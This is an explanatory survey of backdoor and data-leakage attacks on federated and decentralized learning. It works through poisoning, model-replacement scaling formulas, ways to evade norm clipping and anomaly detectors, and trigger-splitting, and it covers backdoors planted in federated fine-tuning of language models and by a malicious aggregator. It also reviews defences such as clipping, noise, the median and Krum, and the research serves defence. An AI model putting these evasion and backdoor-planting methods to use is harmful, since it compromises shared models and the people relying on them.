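# Backdoor and data-leakage attacks on federated learning, with and without a central server

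## What is federated learning, and what replaces the server when it is removed?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. In decentralized learning, also called decentralized or peer-to-peer federated learning, there is no server, so participants send their models directly to one another and average what they receive. Participants are called clients in a system with a server and peers in a system without one.

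The name comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. People write differently in messages than in Wikipedia articles, so the best text for training a keyboard's next-word predictor is what people actually type. That text also includes their passwords. The proposal was to leave the text on the phone and move the model instead. (The word "decentralized" in the title describes the data. The scheme has a server.)

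Keeping the data on clients' devices does not guarantee privacy, because an update depends on the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a text only by which words occur in it. The non-zero entries of an update to that model can reveal exactly which words the user entered. According to the European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), nobody should assume that the data devices exchange in federated learning are anonymous. A second weakness is that the server cannot inspect the clients' data, so it has no direct way to check that an update came from honest training.

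### One round with a server

A neural network can be treated as a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. In stochastic gradient descent, a computer calculates the gradient on a small batch of examples, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

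McMahan and colleagues built federated averaging, usually shortened to FedAvg, on top of this. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks some clients at random, and they download the current shared model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client uploads the parameters it ends up with.
4. The server averages the uploaded parameters, giving more weight to clients with more data.

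In symbols, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the average. Suppose a client with 100 examples returns the value 2 for some parameter, and a client with 300 examples returns 4. The new shared value is (100 × 2 + 300 × 4) / 400, or 3.5.

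*A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) notes that instead of the trained model's parameters, clients can upload either the difference between the trained model and the one they downloaded, or the raw gradient. If a client uploads parameters, the server can compute the difference by subtracting the model it sent out. If the client took only one training step, the difference is the gradient multiplied by the step size. After several steps, it is a sum of gradients, each computed at a slightly different model, which makes it harder to reconstruct the client's data.

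McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks produces a useful model. They used two networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg benefits from this because every client in a round starts from the same downloaded model. In the 2016 paper's experiments, the extra local training cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending one gradient per round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) still lists FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in real use.

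### Phones by the million, institutions by the dozen

The term "federated learning" covers two rather different kinds of system. In the cross-device kind, the clients are phones or other devices. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the server typically picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from a population of a million to ten billion, and training runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A phone typically joins only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Five percent or more of the chosen devices drop out before the round ends, and any one phone will probably take part only once in training a given model.

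In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are between 2 and 100 organisations. They are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. Medical records are the standard example. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large, but their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them.

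The distinction affects what an attacker can do. A malicious phone may get only one chance, in an average with hundreds or thousands of others, while a malicious hospital in a consortium of ten equal members supplies a tenth of the average in every round. Experience from one setting therefore carries over badly to the other, and most of the large-scale experience comes from phones. Daly and colleagues describe production systems at Google, Apple and Meta whose models have millions of parameters, far fewer than large language models. Researchers have paid less attention to cross-silo systems, according to the interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

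In both settings the clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. Phones would hold IID data if all the world's text messages were shuffled and dealt out to them at random. Real phones hold non-IID data, because each contains the messages of one person, who writes in one or two languages about a handful of subjects. The model that suits one client best may therefore suit the others poorly, and honest clients will send conflicting updates.

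The loss in performance can be large. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection in IoT*, trained a detector of abnormal behaviour on records from industrial and medical devices. With all the data in one place, the detector caught 99.3% of the anomalies. With FedAvg it caught 53.0%, and only 29.0% on the medical devices. The federated detector could still tell the two kinds of record apart, giving an anomaly a higher score than a normal record about 99.5% of the time, so much of the failure probably came from where its scores fell relative to the cut-off for raising an alarm. The comparison measures the total loss from federated training on these data and does not isolate the part due to uneven data.

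### One round without a server

The standard algorithm for decentralized learning is D-PSGD, short for decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, treat it as representative of most of the protocols in the field. All peers begin with the same parameters. In each round, every peer

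1. takes a gradient step on a batch of its own data,
2. sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs,
3. replaces its model with the average of its own and the ones it received.

The topology, a graph of which peers exchange updates with each other, determines each peer's neighbours. The peers might form a ring, a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around, so that every peer has four neighbours), or a complete graph, in which every peer is connected to every other. Designers usually prefer sparse graphs because each peer then has few messages to send. Information from distant peers still arrives, but only after being blended into the models of the peers in between, which is why the third step is called gossip averaging.

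A table of weights, the mixing matrix $W$, describes the averaging exactly:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, \theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

Here $\theta_j^{t+1/2}$ is peer $j$'s model after its local step but before any averaging, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to it, which is zero if the two are not neighbours. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, list the usual requirements: no weight is negative, the matrix is symmetric, and every row and every column adds up to 1. The row condition is needed to make each new model a proper average, and the column condition to keep the mean over the whole network unchanged by the averaging. If each peer takes an unweighted average over itself and its neighbours, the columns add up to 1 only when all peers have the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, better-connected peers count for more.

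A small example shows what this does. Four peers A, B, C and D sit on a ring, in that order, and their models have a single parameter each, with values 0, 4, 8 and 4. Leave out the local training and look only at the averaging. Each peer gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours, so

$$W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

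A server would collect all four values and send their mean, 4, to every peer at once. On the ring, peer A computes (0 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 2.67 and peer C computes (4 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 5.33. B and D happen to get 4 immediately.

| | A | B | C | D | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 21.33 |
| After round 1 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.37 |
| After round 2 | 3.56 | 4 | 4.44 | 4 | 0.26 |
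| After round 3 | 3.85 | 4 | 4.15 | 4 | 0.03 |

The last column shows the consensus distance, which Pasquini and colleagues define as the squared distance between two peers' models, averaged over all pairs. At the start, the six pairs on the ring have squared distances of 16, 64, 16, 16, 0 and 16, which average to 21.33. The consensus distance is zero when all peers hold the same model. With a server, it is zero at the start of every round because all the clients download the same model.

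Four peers on a ring agree quickly, with the gap between A and the mean shrinking to a third of its size each round. Long rings are much slower. With 36 peers and the same rule, the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement shrinks by only about 1% per round. More connections speed up agreement but require more messages. Avent and colleagues note, though, that a sparse graph does not necessarily slow training in practice when the data are IID.

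In real training, peers also take local training steps, which move their models apart while averaging brings them closer together. The models diverge more when the data are non-IID, because each peer's gradient then points towards a model that suits its own data.

The complete graph is the opposite extreme from the ring. Every entry of $W$ is then one quarter, and all four peers reach 4 in a single round, as they would with a server. Pasquini and colleagues use this correspondence to make a fair comparison, because FedAvg does the same computation as D-PSGD on a complete graph when every client takes part in every round and trains on one local batch. However, each peer on a complete graph receives every other peer's individual model, while a client of a server receives only the average.

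### Why remove the server?

Gabrielli and colleagues list the usual reasons for removing the server. If it crashes, training stops for everyone. It has to exchange models with every client it selects, which takes a great deal of bandwidth when there are millions of clients. Everyone also has to trust it to combine the updates correctly and not to pry into the clients' private data. A group of hospitals or companies may have no member or outsider that they all trust to run it.

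Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Avent and colleagues point out that careful engineering can ease the bottleneck at the server, and that a network of peers still has some central authority, because somebody has to choose the model and the algorithm and find the fault when training goes wrong. Peers also become responsible for their own security. Many proponents claim that decentralization improves privacy too, but Pasquini and colleagues argue that removing the server leaves participants more exposed.

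### Who sees what, and who can change what

Security researchers classify attackers as passive or active. A passive attacker, often called "honest but curious", follows the protocol and studies whatever it receives. An active attacker also sends false updates or models. The table below shows what each kind of participant can do in the basic protocols, without added defences. It largely follows the analysis by Pasquini and colleagues.

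| Attacker | What it sees, even if passive | What it can change, if active |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The shared model in each round it joins | One update per round, which the server averages with the others |
| Server | Each client's update, and the model that client started from | The model it sends to any client, and the shared model itself |
| Peer | Each neighbour's update, but nothing directly from anyone else | The update it sends to each neighbour, and it can send each a different one |

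A peer receives individual updates, as a server does, but contributes only a share of each average it enters, as a client does. The size of that share depends on the topology. If $m$ models go into a plain average, each has a weight of $1/m$. In a server-based system with 36 clients, all taking part, each client contributes a 36th of the average. On a ring of 36 peers, where each peer averages its own model with those of its two neighbours, a peer contributes a third of each neighbour's average but has no direct influence on the averages of peers further away. These weights limit an attacker's influence only if the values it submits are of ordinary size, because a plain average does not limit how far an enormous value can shift the result.

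An active attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model acts normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. If 900 of 1,000 images with the pattern produce it, the rate is 90%.

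Other attackers try to learn about the training data. In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs training examples, such as recognisable photographs, from the gradient that a participant computed on them. In membership inference, the attacker only tries to determine whether a given example was in a participant's training data. Even that can be harmful if the data are a cancer clinic's records.

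The main defence against false updates is robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that limits or removes outliers instead of taking a plain average. A simple example is taking the median of each parameter. The two main tools against data theft are secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of several updates but not the individual ones, so a server that uses it no longer has the view of separate updates described in the table above. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change the probabilities of the possible outcomes only by a bounded amount. Developers obtain it by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise. Daly and colleagues report that Google has used differential privacy for more than thirty language models in its phone keyboard, in a version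 where the server adds the noise and users have to trust that it does.

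## How does one malicious participant plant a backdoor through a server?

A malicious client plants a backdoor by building the hidden behaviour into the update it sends. The behaviour has to survive the server's averaging in that round and the honest clients' training in every later round.

### Poisoned data, and why averaging weakens it

The simplest attack is data poisoning, in which the client tampers with its own training data but otherwise follows the protocol. Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, give the example of a model that reads traffic signs. The attacker picks a target label, such as "speed limit", and a trigger, such as a yellow square in the bottom-right corner. It adds the square to some of its training images and relabels them "speed limit". A model trained on the mixture reads ordinary signs correctly but reads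 any sign with the square as a speed limit.

The attacker has to alter enough examples for the model to learn the trigger, but not so many that it gets worse at its ordinary task. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) altered between 5 and 20 images in each batch of 64 in their main image experiments. When they altered whole batches of handwritten digits, in an attack that also magnified the poisoned updates, the shared model gave every image the target label. The attack success rate was 100%, but accuracy on normal digits was about 10%, which would be easy to notice.

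Poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on a single computer, but federated averaging weakens the attack. With ten equally weighted clients, only a tenth of the malicious change reaches the shared model, and honest training in later rounds reduces it further. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that averaging cancelled most of the poisoned client's contribution and that the shared model quickly lost the backdoor. Poisoning worked only if the server selected the attacker often, and even then it was very slow.

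### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited the server's inability to verify updates. In their attack, called model replacement, the malicious client scales up its update to cancel the effect of averaging.

Let $G$ be the shared model at the start of a round and $L_1, \dots, L_m$ the models that $m$ equally weighted clients return. The server's average, written in terms of changes to $G$, is

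$$G' = G + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

Suppose client $m$ is malicious. It has trained a backdoored model $X$ on its own machine and wants $G'$ to equal $X$. Setting $G' = X$ and solving for $L_m$ gives

$$L_m = G + m(X - G) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i - G)$$

The attacker does not know the last term, which is the sum of the honest clients' changes. But once the shared model has nearly converged, honest clients have little left to correct, and their remaining changes mostly reflect peculiarities of their own data and tend to cancel. The sum is then close to zero, and the attacker can leave it out:

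$$L_m \approx G + m(X - G)$$

The attacker multiplies the change it wants by $m$, the number of clients in the round, to cancel the server's division by $m$.

Suppose there are ten clients, and one parameter is currently 2.0 but must be 2.5 for the backdoor to work as intended. If the attacker submits 2.5 and the nine honest clients return 2.0, the average is 2.05. If the attacker instead submits 2.0 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.0, the average is (9 × 2.0 + 7.0) / 10 = 2.5. This assumes that the honest clients' changes add up to zero, but small errors in that assumption do little harm. If the changes add up to 0.3, the parameter ends up at 2.53. Early in training, however, all nine honest clients might raise the parameter by 0.2. It would then end up at 2.68, and the backdoor might not work.

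The multiplier the attacker needs depends on how the server combines updates. If clients with more data get more weight, the attacker has to multiply its update by the total number of examples in the round divided by the number it holds (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, *Attack of the Tails*, 2020). Some servers also move the shared model only part of the way towards the average, which calls for a larger multiplier. In the 2018 image experiments, the server moved the model a tenth of the way, so with ten clients per round the multiplier was 100.

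Wang and colleagues object that model replacement requires a nearly converged model and near-perfect knowledge of such settings. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise calls it highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had partial answers to both points. Models in use keep training after they converge, and an attacker who does not know the multiplier can raise it each round and test whether the backdoor works. The objection seems weaker for a consortium of ten hospitals, where each member probably knows how many others there are and takes part in every round. A phone in a round with 999 others would have to multiply its change by about 1,000.

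### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. One was classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 simulated clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The other task was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users. Each user was a client, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

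These triggers are semantic, meaning they are part of an ordinary input's content. A pixel-pattern trigger works only if the attacker can alter the image before the model receives it, whereas anyone can photograph a green car or type the start of the sentence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine a car's vision system that misclassifies a certain billboard advertisement as a stop sign. The backdoor would affect every car running the model, without further action by the attacker.

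One malicious update in one round raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% on both tasks without reducing ordinary accuracy. Data poisoning alone failed in the same one-round test. The backdoors then faded, some much faster than others. Even one of the weaker backdoors, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted in very early rounds soon disappeared because honest updates are large at that stage and overwrite them.

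The image results come from very few photographs. CIFAR-10 contains only 30 suitable images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars with striped walls behind them. For each trigger, the attacker trained on all but three of the images, and the success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of those three.

The more clients an attacker controls, the more often one is selected for a round. In the image task, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, 0.01% of the users, or about eight people, were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. With 100 users chosen per round, those eight can expect to be selected about once in total over that period, so the result depends on a single injection lasting for many rounds. For data poisoning to achieve a similar effect, the paper's introduction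 gives a figure of 400 malicious users, while its results section gives 2.5% of users, or about 2,000. Even on the lower figure, model replacement needed a fiftieth as many malicious clients.

### Making the update look normal

A server that can see individual updates can easily spot a magnified one. It might reject any update that is too large, or use a defence called norm clipping, which shrinks the update to a maximum size. Size here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

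The simpler of two countermeasures by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is to magnify the update only as far as the limit allows. If the limit is $S$, the multiplier is

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - G \rVert}$$

Suppose the change from $G$ to $X$ has size 3 and the server accepts updates up to size 15. The multiplier is then 5, and with ten clients the shared model moves halfway to $X$, which can be enough to plant the backdoor. In the word task, full replacement needed a multiplier of 100, but smaller ones also gave high success rates.

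Against a more sophisticated detector, the attacker can include evasion in its training objective, a method called constrain-and-scale. Instead of minimising only the classification loss, it minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{class} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

The first term measures errors on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, for instance by its distance from $G$. A lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on looking normal. The method assumes the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

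Wang and colleagues use projected gradient descent to keep the attacker's change within a fixed size limit. During training, the attacker periodically moves its model back to the nearest point within a chosen distance of the shared model.

The attacker also needs a smaller update when the trigger is rare and the target word is common, which makes the attack easier. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of size 53.3 to make "delicious" follow "pasta from Astoria is". Replacing "is" with "tastes", a much rarer word in the training text, reduced the size to 26.7. Keeping "is" but changing the target word to the rarer "palatable" raised the size to 89.5.

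### Using inputs that honest clients rarely see

Rare triggers also help the attacker because honest clients have few examples that would teach the model the correct answer. Wang and colleagues used this to build edge-case backdoors. They define an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs $x$ all satisfy $P_X(x) \le p$ for some small positive $p$, where $P_X$ is the probability distribution of the data. The inputs are unusual but real, and the attacker can give them any label. For CIFAR-10, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in the dataset, as trucks. For a digit reader, they labelled sevens from old Swedish church records as ones.

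Wang and colleagues tried five tasks, from image classification with 200 clients to next-word prediction with 80,000. In the tests against defences, an attacker took part in one round out of ten. Data poisoning, which had done badly in earlier work, could now plant a backdoor without magnification, though some defences still stopped it. The researchers report that edge-case attacks in general succeed when 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious.

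The attacker still had to mix edge cases with other data. The attacks worked well when more than half of its examples were edge cases, but edge cases alone gave weak results. The backdoor also weakened when honest clients held some of the same edge cases with correct labels, though it remained fairly strong even when they held half of them.

Such a backdoor affects only rare inputs, so an attacker who wants a car to misread ordinary stop signs cannot use it. Wang and colleagues expect the harm to fall mainly on small groups, such as people whose handwriting or dress is unusual in the training data.

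They also give a theoretical reason to expect that backdoors will be hard to rule out. Many neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a wrong answer. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ are enough to fool a network on each of $k$ inputs. Then, under certain conditions, changing the weights of one layer by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

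produces the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs while leaving the answers on normal data unchanged. Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses, and it is larger when those responses are easier to tell apart. The theorem shows that a backdoored set of weights exists. It does not show that a client can reach those weights through a server's average, so the practical claim depends on the experiments. A second result is that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. That does not prevent a detector from working on many real models.

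### Using parameters that honest clients rarely change

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, tackled forgetting through the model's parameters instead of its inputs. In a typical round, a small number of parameters account for most of the size of the honest update. If the backdoor depends on one of these, honest training will probably overwrite it soon. Their attacker therefore

1. looks at the shared model's last update to estimate which parameters honest clients change most,
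2. marks the top few percent,
3. trains on poisoned data as before, but sets the gradient to zero for every marked parameter.

This adds one line to an existing attack. Marking too many parameters is counterproductive, and durability improved only while the marked share was small.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a next-word predictor across 8,000 simulated devices. Ten devices took part in each round, and the server applied norm clipping. The attacker joined for a limited number of rounds and then left. Without the extra line, the attack success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With it, the rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. This was a favourable case, since their summary says only that backdoors last twice as long as with the best earlier attacks.

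Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) later tested their own adaptation of Neurotoxin in *SoK*, a systematization of research on distributed backdoors. They found that an attacker using it did worse than one using ordinary data poisoning, but caution that the adaptation may be weaker than the tuned original.

### Fitting the trigger to the model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses a trigger and then changes the model to respond to it. An attacker can also search for a trigger that suits the model. Such a trigger may push the model towards the target label even before any poisoning, so the malicious update needs to change the model less.

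The shared model keeps changing, which makes it hard to plant a backdoor that lasts. According to *A3FL* (2023), earlier attackers optimised the trigger on their own client's model and ignored how the other clients' training would affect the shared model. The trigger was much less effective on the shared model, and its success rate dropped quickly once the attacker could no longer take part. The A3FL attack instead adapts the trigger adversarially to try to keep it working as the shared model changes. IBA ("irreversible backdoor attack", 2023) also optimises its trigger.

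*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for learning without a server, compares these attacks across many combinations of defence, dataset and data split. IBA reached a success rate of at least 50% in 75% of the combinations, A3FL in 35% and Neurotoxin in 21%. *BackDFL* attributes the higher success of IBA and A3FL to their optimised triggers. These figures may not apply to systems with a server, and they vary greatly by dataset. IBA overcame every defence on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs with IID data, six defences kept its success rate below 10%.

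A backdoor's success may also depend on the neural network's architecture. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used fractal triggers, which repeat a pattern at several scales. They report that networks with several paths between layers amplify and retain these triggers even when the attacker poisons few examples.

### Does it help to split the trigger?

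Several malicious clients can also split a trigger among themselves. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of Xie and colleagues, the trigger for images consists of four small bars. Each of four attackers trains on images with just one bar, so that its update stands out less. The shared model learns to respond to all four bars together, even though no client trains on the complete trigger.

In one experiment with handwritten digits, the four attackers sent magnified updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, a single attacker sent one magnified update with the complete trigger in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still had a success rate of 89%, against 21% for the complete one. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor more persistent.

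That comparison changes two things at once, because the split attack also uses four poisoned updates instead of one. Xie and colleagues matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared split and complete triggers used by the same attackers. They then made that comparison in 875 training runs on image classifiers. Most runs had 100 clients, of which ten took part in each round, and the attackers did not magnify their updates.

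| Change to the attack | Average effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Four or fourteen attackers instead of one, all with the complete trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 percentage points |
| Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with equal tuning | −16.5 to +18.5 percentage points |

The ranges cover different datasets, networks and measurement times. Adding attackers helped the attack in every configuration, while splitting the trigger sometimes helped it and sometimes hurt it.

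Lian and colleagues also repeated the magnified attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds of honest training, four attackers who each injected one piece of the trigger did 8.5 points better than one attacker who injected the complete trigger once, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers who each injected the complete trigger did 22.8 points better than the single attacker, and one attacker who injected it four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the number of poisoned updates. A hospital that takes part in every round can send them all itself, but a phone that takes part only once would need other attackers to help.

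Splitting the trigger can still help, depending on where the pieces are. With the four bars close together, as in the original attack, splitting reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 9.6 points after 100 honest rounds. With the bars in the four corners of the image, it raised the rate by 16.6 points. Xie and colleagues, however, had reported low success with pieces in the corners, and suggested that the network could not recognise pieces so far apart as one trigger. Their attackers sent magnified updates in a few chosen rounds, while those in the 2026 corner tests sent ordinary updates whenever the server picked them, which may explain some of the disagreement. Lian and colleagues also found that corner placement did very badly in small networks when the attackers trained only briefly. They ran the corner tests after seeing their main results, with five runs per configuration, so the benefit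 needs confirmation.

There is firmer evidence that the split attack plants several partly working triggers. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece typically had 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defender who tests only the complete pattern could therefore miss some of the partial triggers.

### Language models

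Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small word predictors. Participants can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model, which means continuing to train a general model on their own private text. To reduce communication, they may train and send only a small set of added parameters. The algebra of model replacement applies to any parameters the server averages, including these, but an attacker cannot use it to predict how long the backdoor will last.

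In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on ten tasks, one of which used GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters. The attacker tried to make the model complete sentences about people of certain nationalities or skin colours with insults. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these results may not hold for today's models.

*FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored, and adapts data-poisoning attacks from ordinary training to study it. A malicious client can use several triggers, choose what share of its examples to poison, and decide which updates to upload. The paper also argues that language models' better grasp of meaning allows more varied attacks and makes them harder to detect. Lian and colleagues list splitting text triggers among clients as an open problem, so their results for image patches may not carry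 over to text.

The server itself could also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines this case for question-answering systems. The server may have no suitable training text of its own, but the gradients it receives can leak the clients' text. The attack uses this leakage to plant a backdoor when the model is ready for deployment. Because the server adds the backdoor to the finished model, averaging does not dilute it, and checks on the clients' updates would not reveal it.

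## How well can a server keep backdoors out?

In the basic protocol, the server receives each client's update separately. Before combining the updates, it can shrink large ones, discard unusual ones, or replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme values. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates and rule out most of these defences. Even without secure aggregation, the server cannot see the clients' data, so every defence relies on an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can evade the defence, and honest clients with unusual data may violate the assumption.

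### Clipping and noise

The cheapest check is on size. Norm clipping with a limit $M$ turns an update $\Delta_k$ into

$$\Delta_k' = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

In the earlier example with ten clients, an attacker that wants to move a parameter from 2.0 to 2.5 can do so in one round by submitting a change of 5.0 if there is no defence. If this parameter is the whole model and the server limits each client's change to 0.5, about the size of a large honest change, the server shrinks the attacker's change to a tenth. The shared parameter then moves only to 2.05.

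If the attacker takes part in every round and honest training undoes none of the shift, the parameter still reaches 2.5 after ten rounds. Honest training usually undoes some of it. If it undoes half of the shift each round, the parameter never exceeds 2.1, but if it undoes only a tenth, the parameter still gradually approaches 2.5. Clipping therefore works best when attackers take part rarely and honest clients hold data that contradict the backdoor.

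*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping, in which the server shrinks any update larger than a set limit, on digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. Honest clients could hold the same sevens with correct labels, and the attacker knew the limit. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor while barely reducing ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

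Adding a little random noise after clipping at 5 weakened the backdoor further. This combination is called weak differential privacy because the noise is too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

How much clipping and noise help varies by task. According to *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, and a tighter clipping limit with added noise cut it to 16%. For next-word prediction on Reddit posts, clipping left the success rates of three backdoors at 60% to 70%, and noise lowered two of them by only five points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits and noise strict enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

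*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the worst case, in which the attacker knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update of the round before sending its own. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. When the server clipped updates, the attacker scaled its own to the clipping limit. One malicious client reached a success rate of 90%, and the researchers report that this works at any limit loose enough for the model to learn properly. The attacker needs to know only the limit, so assuming full knowledge doesn't make this attack much less realistic.

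### The middle value of each parameter

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. To compute the trimmed mean, the server drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients it expects, and averages the rest.

Suppose nine honest clients return 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2. The attacker can send an extreme value, 7.0, or match the highest honest one, 2.2.

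| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 7.0 | Result if it sends 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 2.02 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Trimmed mean, $m = 1$ | 2.025 | 2.025 |

With the trimmed mean, the attacker gains nothing by sending a more extreme value. The attacker still shifts the result by 0.025, since the trimmed mean of the nine honest values alone is 2.0. A network has millions of parameters, and small shifts in many of them can together create a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues exploited this in a related rule, median-of-means, in which the server averages random groups of clients and takes the median of the group averages. One malicious client out of 20 failed to break the rule, but two reached a success rate of 99.8%.

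Non-IID data make defense harder in two ways. First, honest values are more spread out, which gives the attacker a wider range to hide in. Second, if only two clients in ten hold examples of some class, the parameters that class needs may change only in those two updates, and the median will exclude those changes.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

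$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n - m - 2$ updates closest to $u_i$, out of $n$ in the round. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The method requires $n > 2m + 2$, so most clients must be honest.

In the example above, $n$ is 10 and $m$ is 1, so each score covers seven neighbours. A client that returned 2.0 scores 0.08 and an attacker that sent 7.0 scores about 172, so the server keeps 2.0.

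Krum uses one client's update per round and discards the rest, which lowers accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum largely avoids this loss by averaging several low-scoring updates, and it reached 86.2%.

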